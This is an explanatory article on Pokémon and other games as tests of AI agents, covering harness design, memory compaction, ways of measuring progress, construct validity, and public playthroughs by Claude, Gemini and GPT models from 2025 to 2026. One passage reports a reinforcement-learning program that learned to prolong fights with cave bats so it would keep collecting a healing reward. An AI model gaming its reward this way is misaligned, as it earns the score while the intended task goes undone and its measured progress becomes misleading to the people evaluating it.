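# Pokémon and other games as tests of general AI agents, and what makes a game a fair test

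## What playing Pokémon asks of an AI agent

Pokémon is a series of role-playing video games, begun in 1996, in which the player travels through a fictional region, catching creatures and training them to fight those of other trainers. Since February 2025, AI companies, academics and hobbyists have also used the games to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. In these tests the model acts as an *agent*, which means that it pursues a goal by repeatedly observing a situation, choosing an action and seeing the result. A model has to make thousands of these decisions to finish a Pokémon game, and an early mistake, such as a wrong belief about where a cave's exit is, can waste hours of play. This attracts testers because they want to know whether a model can keep pursuing a goal through a long task.

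### From Pallet Town to the League

The main Pokémon games follow a common plan. In Pokémon Red and its 2004 remake, FireRed, the player looks down on a map of square tiles and starts in a village called Pallet Town. Professor Oak lets the player choose one of three creatures. A rival takes the one with an advantage over the player's and starts a battle. The player then follows Route 1 north to Viridian City, where a shop clerk hands over a parcel to take back to Oak. Next, the player crosses a forest maze to Pewter City, which has the first of eight *gyms*, each with a leader who awards a badge to anyone who wins. After passing through a cave called Mt. Moon and reaching Cerulean City, the player can tackle many of the remaining tasks in any order. The player needs all eight badges to enter the Pokémon League, a final series of battles against four experts and the Champion.

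Battles are turn-based. A Pokémon knows up to four moves and can use each a limited number of times before it needs rest. Types work like rock-paper-scissors, so a water move does double damage to a fire Pokémon. If the whole team faints, the player wakes up at the last healing station visited and has to walk back.

Few of these tasks are hard on their own. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained programs to play the game's opening hours and found that they struggled with sequences of tasks. One errand near Cerulean City requires three simple interactions in a fixed order inside a small house, and leaving the house resets them. In one configuration, 71% of runs reached the house and 19% finished the errand. Later, a small tree blocks the way to the third gym. To remove it, the player must find an item, own a Pokémon that can learn the move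 Cut, teach it the move through a menu, and use the move in front of the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this, and none of the trained programs got past the tree.

A language model also has to work out what the pixels on the screen mean. In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, puts this first among the difficulties.

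### One turn of play

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Qingze Hu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 play a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. The July 2026 run shows unusually clearly how a model plays the game, because Hu published every frame and the harness code. On each turn, Hu's program took a screenshot, doubled its size and sent it to the model with the model's own notes and a fixed question about what to do. The model reasoned briefly in text and named the buttons to press, an average of 3.3 per turn. The program pressed them, waited until the picture stopped changing, and took the next screenshot. Each decision counts as one *action*, however many presses it contains.

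Early on Route 1, Fable 5 walked north into a ledge, a low step that the character can jump down but not climb. It had to infer the obstacle because a model gets no picture between the first and last button presses in a sequence, as Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025) explained of an earlier Claude. Five steps into a wall can leave the model with a screenshot much like the one before. Fable 5 tried different points along the ledge, found the gap and wrote a rule in its notes: "ledges only crossable downward — use the path gaps".

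The software around the model is the *harness*. It feeds the model observations, carries out its actions and may add tools, maps or memory. Hu's harness is about 800 lines of code and has one tool for buttons and one for notes. It is *vision-only*, meaning that the model learns about the game only from screenshots, apart from its own notes and summaries. Other harnesses give the model more help. In Claude Plays Pokémon, the public stream Anthropic launched in February 2025, each screenshot came with *game-state data*, facts the harness read from the game's memory and passed on as text. According to the blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon*, these included the character's coordinates, the team's health and the walkable tiles on screen, and a separate tool could walk the character to a chosen tile. With that kind of help, the ledge on Route 1 would hardly have been a problem, so a score reflects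 both the model and the harness.

### What the model can keep in view

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the history with each one. That history has to fit into the *context window*, the limited amount of text and images a model can process at once. In the 2025 stream, the window held 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than a playthrough produces.

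The usual solution is *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a short summary so that the model can continue. Hu's harness did this every 20 turns. It prompted the model to summarize where it was, what had worked and what it planned to do next, then deleted the rest of the history, including the pictures. The model delivered Oak's parcel by turn 278, after about thirteen compactions. It still had its rule about ledges because its *notes* were stored outside the history. The harness showed them to the model on every turn, and only the model could change them. Hu reports that the model never struggled with a ledge again in that run.

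Compaction loses information, and how much it loses depends partly on when it happens. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two common triggers. Some harnesses wait until the window is nearly full, by which time old errors have been confusing the model for many steps. Others summarise at fixed intervals, as Hu's does, and can interrupt a line of reasoning. In one web-research task, a badly timed summary lost four facts that the model had already verified. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of compaction on 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work. Before compaction, models had solved every task in all three runs. Afterwards, average accuracy was 56.7%, and the best model reached 68.5%. None of these tasks was a game, but an agent partway through a task in Pokémon runs the same risk.

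Notes can do harm too. In one of Hu's earlier runs, a small model wrote down "All movement directions fail" and then relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. Models also differ greatly in what they write down. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two Claude models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Sonnet 3.5 had filled 31 files, mostly with dialogue from game characters, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files, one of them a list of lessons from its own failures. The notes did not necessarily cause the difference, since the later model was better at much else.

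### Counting progress

Few test runs reach the end of the game, so testers set *milestones*, such as delivering a parcel or earning a gym badge, and count how many each run reaches. Hu's run reached these milestones as follows.

| Milestone | Turn | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| First Pokémon, first battle won | 72 | $1.58 |
| Oak's parcel delivered | 278 | $7.24 |
| Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten | 679 | $21.85 |
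| Arrival in Pewter City | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| First gym badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |

The steps vary widely in length. Getting from the last forest trainer to Pewter City took about 700 turns, more than all the earlier steps combined, so a run that stopped at turn 1,300 would get the same score on this list as one that stopped at turn 700.

Actions give a finer measure, provided everyone counts alike. Pleines and colleagues count every button press as a step, and their skilled human players needed about 5,400 steps to win the first badge in Red. Set beside Hu's 1,785 turns, that makes the model look three times as economical as people. But 1,785 turns at 3.3 presses each come to nearly 5,900 presses, and the advantage is gone. (Even this comparison is loose, since Red and FireRed are different versions of the game.)

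Ranking agents by time can give a different order from ranking them by number of actions. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 contest in which programs raced through 15 milestones to the first gym of Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series. The game kept running while the programs computed their next action. The team Heatz won in 40 minutes and 13 seconds, with 1,608 actions. The team Deepest used the fewest actions, 649, but came fifth. Heatz had trained a neural network that reacts quickly, while Deepest relied on a language model that takes much longer over each choice. The difference was milder in the organisers' own trials with five language models, where Gemini 3 Flash finished faster than Gemini 3 Pro but used more actions. Completion time matters to someone waiting for a job to be done, but the action count is a better guide to the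 quality of an agent's decisions.

The length of a run also depends on whether it is measured in wall-clock time or game time. Hu's 2,000 turns took 6 hours and 45 minutes of wall-clock time but only about 19 minutes on the game's own clock. Hu describes the game as running in real time, without pauses, which is hard to reconcile with that difference. An emulator (the software that imitates the console) that paused between inputs would explain it, and Hu did tell the model that the game "only advances when you act".

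Tokens and dollars are the least stable units, because a bill depends on the provider's prices and the skill of whoever wrote the harness as well as on the play. A badge may cost less a year later even if the play hasn't improved. Most of what Hu's harness sent on a typical turn was history that the provider had already stored and billed at a tenth of the normal rate, and Hu mentions a one-line coding mistake that added 24% to the cost of a run.

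### From chess programs to language models

Researchers tested AI on games long before anyone tried Pokémon. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists the famous programs: TD-Gammon in backgammon, Chinook in checkers, Deep Blue in chess, AlphaGo in Go, Libratus and DeepStack in poker, and AlphaStar in StarCraft. All were *specialist systems*, built or trained for one game.

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced a broader test in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, using software that gave programs access to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. They wanted games that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might really face, and made by outsiders, so that experimenters couldn't design the test to favour a particular method. They tuned their learning methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others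 chosen at random. The program first played 5,000 practice rounds of each test game, though, so the general learning method produced a separate specialist for each one.

Language models made it possible to test an agent on a game without first training it on that game. *BALROG* (2024) tested them this way on six games. They did passably on the easier ones, came nowhere near solving the dungeon game NetHack, and did worse when given images as well as text. Claude Plays Pokémon took the same approach. Its developer, David Hershey, told Engadget that Anthropic had not trained Claude to play Pokémon Red, although Claude knew the names of the gym leaders and their order.

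A specialist program's score reflects both its practice at the game and the guidance its designers build in. Pleines and colleagues found that their programs reached no milestones without a reward for each new tile visited. When they also rewarded healing, one version learned to drag out fights with cave bats so that it would keep being healed. A language model gets a written instruction and no such reward, but its training data may include a dozen walkthroughs of the game. Testers today can't keep a game out of that data the way Bellemare and colleagues could keep their 50 test games out of the tuning stage.

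### When a score measures what it is named for

Delivering a parcel to Professor Oak matters mainly as evidence of a broader ability, such as planning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines *construct validity*, a term from psychology, as the degree to which a score gives evidence for a claim about what the tester wants to measure. The paper divides a test into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In Hu's case, the phenomenon might be pursuing a goal over a long time, the task playing FireRed from screenshots, and the metric the milestones a model reaches in 2,000 turns. The claim would be that Fable 5 can carry out long jobs.

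Any step in the chain can fail. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models, and only about half the papers offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Hu, who played through to the first badge only once, warns that a second run might be much faster or slower.

Bean and colleagues' advice to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon" is hard to follow with Pokémon. A model that never gets past the ledge on Route 1 may plan badly, or it may plan well but fail to see the gap. They suggest testing such side skills separately so that testers can tell these failures apart. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds a check that compares scores across tests. Scores meant to measure the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity),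 and they should correlate less with scores for different abilities (discriminant validity). If Pokémon tests long-range planning, models that do well at it should also do well at other long tasks. A strong correlation with only general knowledge, for example, would be a bad sign.

An agent may make progress in Pokémon by recalling what it already knows about the game rather than by planning. Fable 5 wrote the parcel errand into its notes, naming the item and the shop where it would get it, 141 turns before the game first mentioned a parcel. A tester who sees only the milestone at turn 278 cannot tell how much of the errand the model planned and how much it remembered.

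## Why a long game might test planning and memory

The argument for testing AI on Pokémon depends on the game being easy. A capable model would find few of its individual decisions hard, because it knows that water beats fire and that a hurt team should rest before the next gym. Children finish the game, and *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (Aleta and Moreno, 2018) reports that an average player needs about 26 hours. So if a model can make each decision and still can't finish, it must lack something that connects the decisions. It may lose track of the goal, forget what it has already tried, or fail to notice a mistake. Karten and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing facts about Pokémon from making long chains of decisions.

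*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a blog post written during the 2025 stream, applies this reasoning to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It rates the model's short-term reasoning as good, its memory and self-management as poor, and its play as worse than a six-year-old's. The stream showed many such failures. In one run, Engadget reports, Claude deliberately let its whole team faint to escape from Mt. Moon. It woke up at a nearby healing station, wrongly concluded that it had crossed the cave, and deleted all its notes on the cave. Another promising run ended in a loop because Claude never realised that it had to talk to Bill, whose errand near Cerulean City the player must complete to progress.

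### Hershey's reasons, and a gap in the argument

In MLOps Community's interview *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), David Hershey said he worked with Anthropic customers who were building agents and at first just wanted to practise building one himself. He chose Pokémon because it was the project he would enjoy most. He began in June 2024 and tried the game again with each new model.

Pokémon became a way of measuring models because Hershey saw so few alternatives. Most tests give a model one prompt and mark one answer. Hardly any check whether it can take in new information, try something else and make progress over many hours, partly because ten hours of work are hard to grade. Pokémon is simple to grade because, after ten hours, a player either has or hasn't beaten a gym leader. Hershey also liked that Anthropic had not trained the model on the game. He told Engadget that he could have programmed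 a route for Claude to follow, but that this would only have tested how well it follows instructions, which he already knew.

The argument works by elimination, though, so it fails if another explanation hasn't been ruled out. One such explanation is poor vision, which Engadget names among the main reasons for Claude's struggles. Another is the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's surprisingly low scores on a set of puzzle games tripled once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. Anyone who had seen only the low scores could easily have blamed the model's memory, when in fact the harness had been discarding that reasoning.

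A failure also doesn't have to come from one missing ability. In February 2025, The Information asked whether finishing the game would mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. "We'd be a lot closer," said Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic, laughing, and Hershey said that it would make him question some things. Claude has since finished the game. According to *On getting unstuck*, this didn't take a single breakthrough. Successive models gradually got better at memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision until one was just good enough. Hershey had told Engadget that a tiny set of added skills might be enough to win, and that the test would then lose much of its interest. If so, going from failing to finishing can look like a much bigger improvement than it is.

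### What a mistake costs

A long task would demand near-perfect reliability if a single error ended the run. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 finished the game in August 2025 in 6,470 steps, against 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. (These steps must be decisions with several button presses each, rather than steps walked by the game's hero, as TechRadar treats them, because the skilled players recorded by Pleines and colleagues needed about 11,200 presses just to reach Cerulean City.) If one error ended the run, a model that got each action right 99.9% of the time would have a 0.999^6,470 chance of finishing, or about 0.15%. To have an even chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 9,300 actions.

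But a player can undo most errors in Pokémon. *A Crude Analysis of Twitch Plays Pokemon* (Chen, 2014) uses a deliberately simple model of this, in which a player makes the right move with probability *q* and each wrong move cancels one right move. The average gain per move is then *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, so a game that takes *n* moves without errors takes *n*/(2*q* − 1) moves on average. In this model, anyone who is right more than half the time is certain to finish eventually, and greater accuracy only shortens the time it takes.

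Some stretches of the game are harsher than that. On a path along the top of a ledge, one press of "down" can send the character back to the start of the stretch. If every error does this, a player needs *k* right moves in a row, which takes an average of (1/*q*<sup>*k*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *q*) moves. The table compares the three cases for players of different accuracy.

| Right moves | Chance of 100 in a row without an error | Average moves to advance 100, if an error costs one move | Average moves to cross 20 tiles, if an error means starting again |
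|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 100 | 20 |
| 99% | 37% | 102 | 22 |
| 90% | 0.003% | 125 | 72 |
| 60% | practically none | 500 | about 68,000 |
| 51% | practically none | 5,000 | about 1.4 million |

Most of Pokémon resembles the third column, but it is easier still because players never lose a badge or have to repeat a finished errand, which limits how far a bad player can fall back. In Chen's model, a player who is right only 49% of the time drifts backwards and has about a 2% chance of ever advancing 100 moves. In Pokémon, the same player would probably finish the game given unlimited time.

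*The Environment*, part of a write-up by hobbyists who trained a program on Pokémon Red, lists several mistakes that can make the game impossible to finish. A player can lose a Pokémon needed later, have no room in the bag for an essential item, or run out of money with no way to earn more before the Safari Zone, a park that charges admission. Such mistakes are rare, so Pokémon mostly tests how well a player recovers from mistakes that can be undone.

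The simple model also overestimates how well an AI agent recovers, because Chen assumes that a player who has just made a mistake is as likely as ever to get the next move right. A language model's mistakes tend to cluster because it repeatedly acts on the same false assumption, which it may have written into its notes. In Hu's abandoned run, the small model relied on one wrong note and never checked it, rather than being slightly inaccurate on every turn. How long a model takes to recheck such an assumption is a better measure of its planning and memory than its average accuracy.

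### The crowd that finished Pokémon Red

On 12 February 2014, an anonymous programmer put Pokémon Red on the streaming site Twitch and let viewers press the buttons by typing commands into the chat. More than a million people took part in Twitch Plays Pokémon. Commands arrived much faster than the game could carry them out, so most had no effect. *Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch* (2019) explains that, in practice, the system drew each button at random, with the odds set by how many people had typed it. Players saw the result 20 to 30 seconds late. Some sabotaged the run, and the crowd accidentally released some of its strongest Pokémon for good. The crowd still finished the game in about 17 days.

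The programmer had chosen Pokémon partly because it is hard not to make progress in it, even with very poor play. Chen calculated that if players in a crowd send commands independently and duplicates undo progress, even experts who are right 99% of the time are no longer guaranteed to finish once there are more than 46 of them. Thousands of people, not all of them trying to help, finished anyway, so the real game is evidently more tolerant of mistakes than Chen's model assumes.

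Mistakes did set the crowd back at the ledges. Aleta and Moreno studied one path that a good player can walk in under two minutes and found that the crowd needed more than 15 hours. One stray "down" dropped the character off the path, and no single step could bring it back. This is the problem described in the last column of the table, and the delay made it worse.

The crowd did not play at random. Aleta and Moreno say the game can't be completed that way, and the players shared maps and plans outside the game. When a movement puzzle had held them up for almost 24 hours, the programmer introduced a voting mode in which the game carried out only the most popular command. According to *Crowdsourcing Controller* (2022), voting slowed the character down but let the players beat the hardest parts. The crowd knew where to go but mostly lacked precise control. Aleta and Moreno also found that players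 who departed from the average behaviour were key to the crowd's success. Someone in a crowd will always try another button, but a single model may keep acting on the same conclusion.

Finishing the game is weak evidence of how well an agent planned, and the time or number of actions it needed is better evidence. The crowd took seventeen days, or about 408 hours, which is nearly sixteen times what an average player takes. Karten and colleagues cite a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro took about as long, 406 hours. Comparing them by time is unfair to Gemini, because the game accepted a new command from the crowd every second or so whenever voting was off, while a language model spends most of its hours computing. The crowd may well have pressed a million buttons. Compared by actions, almost any language model that finished would look far better than the crowd, and GPT-5 would look almost three times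 as good as o3, if their harnesses gave them equal help.

### A program that can play only Pokémon

A more basic objection is that the game requires no general ability. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to make the rewarded actions more likely. If this method can produce a small program that plays Pokémon Red and can do nothing else, then playing Pokémon Red is little evidence of general planning.

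Pleines and colleagues came some of the way in February 2025. Their standard network had about two million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of what a large language model has. It saw a shrunken grey picture, a map of the tiles it had visited, its team's health and levels, and a list of completed story events. It earned rewards for four things:

- 2 points for each event, such as beating a trainer or completing a step in the story;
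- 0.005 points for each new tile;
- up to 2.5 points for restoring a Pokémon's health, in proportion to the share restored;
- half a point for each level gained by the team, falling to an eighth of a point once the levels added up to 22.

The researchers put a good deal of human knowledge into these numbers. They picked 22 as a reasonable level for fighting the second gym leader. They also started the program after the parcel errand, because that requires backtracking, and gave it Squirtle, a water Pokémon with an advantage in the first gym. Their choice of rewards had side effects. Healing one badly hurt Pokémon could earn more reward than winning a battle, which helps explain why some versions healed repeatedly to collect it. When the reward for new tiles was ten times as large, the program explored almost constantly and beat the first gym leader in only 4% of runs.

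The standard version reached Mt. Moon in 97% of runs and Cerulean City in 85%, but beat the gym leader there in only 27%. It needed about 25,300 button presses to reach the city, more than twice the skilled human players' average.

In one experiment, the program chose its own first Pokémon and kept taking Charmander, a poor choice for the first gym, because reaching it took one or two fewer presses than reaching the others. The training method discounts future rewards by 0.3% per step, and beating the first gym leader takes more than 3,000 steps. At that distance a reward counts for about a hundredth of one percent of its value, so the program had almost no reason to plan that far ahead. Another experiment gave the network a form of memory. That version reached Cerulean City less often than the standard version, in 49% of runs, but it completed Bill's errand in 48% of all runs, which is nearly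 every run that reached the city. The standard version completed the errand in 11%. Results varied a lot between repetitions, but this experiment is closer to a real test of memory than any public playthrough, because the researchers changed the memory and kept the game the same.

Another project, described on the website of David Rubinstein, one of Pleines's co-authors, trained a network that finished the entire game. *RL Algorithm and Policy*, part of the project's write-up, gives the network's size as about five million parameters, or 20 megabytes. The network could remember at most around 1,000 steps. That was enough to complete a game that takes tens of thousands of button presses, although the team had simplified the game and scripted some actions. The network had learned the route during training, and much of the other information it needed was in the game itself, since a player's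 position, items and badges show what has already happened.

The objection succeeds against the claim that anything able to finish Pokémon must be able to plan. It does not touch a narrower claim about players that nobody built for the game. Rubinstein's network got its competence from practice on Pokémon Red, and there is no reason to expect it to manage an unfamiliar game, let alone an office job. Pleines and colleagues did not even test whether their program could cope with a changed starting position. A language model that has never practised the game must get its competence from somewhere else, and whatever that is might also help with other long tasks. (Whether it does is a matter of comparing scores across tests.)

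Success at Pokémon is good evidence of general planning and memory only if companies leave the game out of training. Outsiders can't check whether they do, and companies have a reason to train on a well-known test. A model whose harness includes a route-finder and a list of objectives written for Pokémon Red is also a weaker test of general ability, because the system is partly built for that game. Memorised walkthroughs weaken the evidence too, even when nobody has trained the model to play.

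### Choosing a better game

The research group Epoch AI chose the board game Earthborne Rangers to test whether models learn from repeated play. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) lists the group's criteria for the game. Models should play it poorly at first, but nothing obvious should prevent them from improving. The game should be obscure, so that models haven't seen it in training. It should combine strategy with turn-by-turn tactics and last fairly long, because models already do well on short puzzles. It should also consist mostly of text, so that difficulty interpreting images can't be the main reason for a low score.

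Pokémon Red has about half of the properties on this list. It is long and has layers of strategy, and models played it poorly at first in 2025. But it is among the best-known games in the world, a player has to read it from images, and several models have now finished it.

NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a proposal that an AI should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or huge amounts of simulated practice. That standard would exclude both Rubinstein's network and a language model that wanders through a game for weeks until something works. A reader's comment on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* takes nearly the opposite position to Epoch AI's on obscurity. The commenter knows from childhood how hard each part of Pokémon is, so a model's success or failure there is easy to interpret.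 With an unfamiliar task, people may guess the difficulty from how clever they think the model is.

Another drawback of an obscure game is that few people have played it. Pleines and colleagues could compare their program with 30 playthroughs by skilled players. When Epoch AI published its results, it had only one experienced player's recollection of a near-perfect game and a rough guess that newcomers would score between 0 and 8 out of 21. It was collecting better human data, but recruiting players for an obscure game takes time, and publishing the test makes the game less obscure.

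A short game may not strain memory at all, but a long one is so slow and expensive that testers play it once and can't tell skill from luck. Pleines and colleagues found that evaluating their program took as long as training it, about 36 hours per run, even though the program made nearly 400 decisions a second. Earthborne Rangers is a compromise, since the part that Epoch AI uses takes a person two to four hours, short enough for the group to have each model play it 10 or 30 times.

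## What the public playthroughs showed, 2025 to 2026

Most of the well-known Pokémon results each come from a single run. Like a medical case report on one patient, a single run can show that an agent is able to succeed, and a careful record can show how its play developed. But one run can't show how often the agent would succeed if the run were repeated, or which parts of the setup were responsible for the success.

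The table covers the main runs up to June 2026. Crystal, a sequel from 2000, has two regions and 16 badges. "Actions" are whatever each project counted as one decision, and a dash means accounts of the run give no figure.

| Model | Game | Date | Help beyond screenshots | Result | Actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Early 2025 | Game-state data, route tool | Three badges | about 35,000 | – |
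| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | March to May 2025 | Game-state data, map, helper models, all changing during the run | Finished | 106,505 | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | From 22 May 2025 | The same kinds of help, fixed in advance | Finished | 36,801 | 406.5 hours |
| o3 | Red | 2025 | More than Claude had | Finished | 18,184 | over 15 days |
| GPT-5 | Red | August 2025 | More than Claude had | Finished | 6,470 | about 7 days |
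| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Late 2025 | Map of explored areas | Finished | 9,454 | 108 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Late 2025 | Game-state data, tools it could write itself | Finished | – | 17 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crystal | Late 2025 | Same as Gemini 3 Pro | Four badges | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | November 2025 to February 2026 | Similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's | Eight badges | about 230,000 | – |
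| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | From February 2026 | Similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's | Eight badges | about 30,000 to reach the last cave | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished May 2026 | Similar, plus zoom and stored screenshots | Finished | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Announced June 2026 | None | Finished | – | – |

### Claude's fifteen months in Pokémon Red

The Information reports that when Hershey first tried the game in 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet couldn't get it going. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in about 35,000 actions. On the public stream, though, the same model had only three badges after more than 200,000 actions. The first run averaged about 12,000 actions per badge and the second about 67,000, so neither is a safe estimate of how fast the model plays.

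Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story, although, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, they reached the same obstacles faster. Opus 4.5 got past those obstacles in late 2025. After about 230,000 steps, it had all eight badges but was stuck in Victory Road, the cave before the Pokémon League.

Two buildings account for about 70% of those steps. In Silph Co., an office tower, the player needs a key card that is lying on the floor. Opus 4.5 kept treating objects on the floor as worthless and spent just over 50,000 steps there before it picked up the card while passing it again. The other building, a mansion with switch-operated doors, took 112,000 steps. The Safari Zone, where viewers had expected trouble, took only 8,000. If the model had picked up the card on its first visit, the whole run would have been about a fifth shorter. A few such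 accidents can change a run's total more than a moderate difference in skill, so the step count from one run is a poor measure of skill.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months. The cave's puzzles require pushing boulders onto floor switches, and the model rarely solved them except by trying every tile. Opus 4.7 solved the puzzles and finished the game in May 2026.

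It is hard to say why Opus 4.7 succeeded. Its harness had new tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots. It also let the model press more buttons per turn, which lowers the step count even if the play is no better. But Anthropic had by then removed some earlier help, including a second Claude that criticised the first one's play. Opus 4.7 was also lucky never to have a Pokémon that knew Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. Earlier Claudes used Dig when they got stuck, and in Victory Road that would have undone their work on the boulders.

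Better vision is the most likely explanation, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in. To confirm it, someone would have to run Opus 4.6 several times with the new tools, and each run would take tens of thousands of steps.

### Gemini and GPT finish first

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue on 28 March 2025. Gemini finished on 2 May, a year before Claude did. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, calls this first run a development run because Zhang was still building the harness while the model played. For example, when Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road but was progressing slowly on the others, Zhang added a second instance of Gemini with instructions for solving such puzzles.

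Zhang's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), says that these interventions improved the model's general reasoning and gave no hints about particular places, with one exception. Zhang told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the game. The first run is therefore evidence that a model could finish with an engineer watching and making repairs, but not that it would have finished alone.

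Zhang addressed that doubt in the second run by fixing the harness in advance. He promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system made progress impossible, and to restart the run if he did. (An earlier attempt, begun on 17 May, ended after five days because viewers wanted Gemini to start at the same time as a new Claude.) Gemini finished in 406.5 hours. Karten and colleagues cite this run, and people who attribute its time to the victory of 2 May make that victory look twice as fast as it was.

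Gemini's second run took half as long as the first and about a third as many actions, even though it included an extra dungeon. Gemini needed five attempts to complete its goal in the Safari Zone, down from 17. But the second run used a newer version of the model, a finished harness and a changed prompt, and better luck may also have helped. *Gemini 2.5* also includes a cleaner comparison, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash played with the same harness and the same first Pokémon. Flash chose its actions much faster but needed more of them, and it often failed to find even fairly simple paths.

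OpenAI's models needed far fewer actions. GPT-5 used less than a fifth as many as Gemini had in its second run. TechRadar puts GPT-5's run at about seven days, against Gemini's 17, so each of GPT-5's actions took more than twice as long on average. Each action may also have included more button presses, and *Gemini 2.5* warns against comparing action counts across projects for this reason. GPT-5 won by training one very strong Pokémon and neglecting the rest of its team, an effective strategy that children have long used.

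*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a 2025 blog post, set a higher standard than finishing the game, which was that models should stop wasting tens of thousands of confused steps on moderate progress. By that standard, GPT-5's run was an advance, and so was GPT-5.1's run of *Pokémon Crystal*, a longer game, in 9,454 steps. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* estimates that GPT-5.1's 108 hours were only about three times what a person would need, and partly credits the map and the prompts.

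Zhang then raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro on stream, using the same harness for both, as he describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent without losing a battle, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four badges.

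The article says the newer model was at least twice as fast and mentions an estimate of eight times. The higher figure matches the token counts, 1.88 billion against a projected 15 billion. Measured in days, the newer model was about four times as fast, at 17 against a projected 69. But the older model never finished, and 69 days is roughly how long it would have taken if it had kept winning badges at the same rate. A model that gets stuck for weeks in one building doesn't progress that steadily. The race is still much better evidence than a comparison between streams, because both models had the same help and a lead of 12 badges is hard to attribute to luck.

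Zhang has asked people not to treat his stream as a benchmark, because Gemini and Claude had different tools and information. The table above should not be treated as a benchmark either. GPT-5.1 finished Crystal in about a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's time, but the harnesses differed and Gemini's 17 days include an optional final battle.

### How the models got stuck

The streams are better evidence of how models fail than of how good they are, because anyone could watch a failure develop for hours and read the model's reasoning as it happened.

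Claude Opus 4.5 had to cut down a small tree to reach the fourth gym. It knew that the move Cut was involved, but according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, it spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling the building, pushing against walls and trying to cut through the roof. It eventually gave up and did something else. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

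When Opus 4.5 was looking for an open path, it walked past a tree in plain view, but it could spot the same tree minutes later, once it had stopped looking for a path. Its vision was the same both times, so poor vision can't fully explain the miss. The post compares the miss to the experiment in which people watching a basketball game fail to notice a man in a gorilla suit. Opus 4.5 also made the opposite mistake, taking a plain grey wall for an elevator after hours of searching for one.

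Viewers disagreed about the cause of a similar failure in Victory Road. Some thought Opus 4.6 couldn't see the floor switches. Another viewer had watched it notice the odd-looking tile, and sometimes suggest that it was a switch, before dismissing it as decoration. Viewers can't settle this from a transcript, because a model may fail to mention something it has processed, or mention something without using it. Asking the model to identify many such tiles outside the game would at least test its vision separately.

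Models from both Google and Anthropic had trouble with detours. In the Rocket Hideout, floor tiles marked with arrows send the player spinning across the room. At one spot, the goal lay to the right, but the only way forward was over two arrow tiles on the left. Opus 4.5 came to this spot dozens of times, seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times, and lost about 9,000 steps there. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled in the same building, where a staircase looked close but could only be reached by a long detour. *Gemini 2.5* calls this a "topological trap" and found it in two other places.

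The two models came from different companies and used different harnesses, so the weakness they shared is more likely to be general. Gemini could solve the spinning maze in one go when Zhang's harness gave the whole puzzle to a separate instance of the model. It seems to have had more trouble when it chose its route a few moves at a time and the destination appeared to be nearby.

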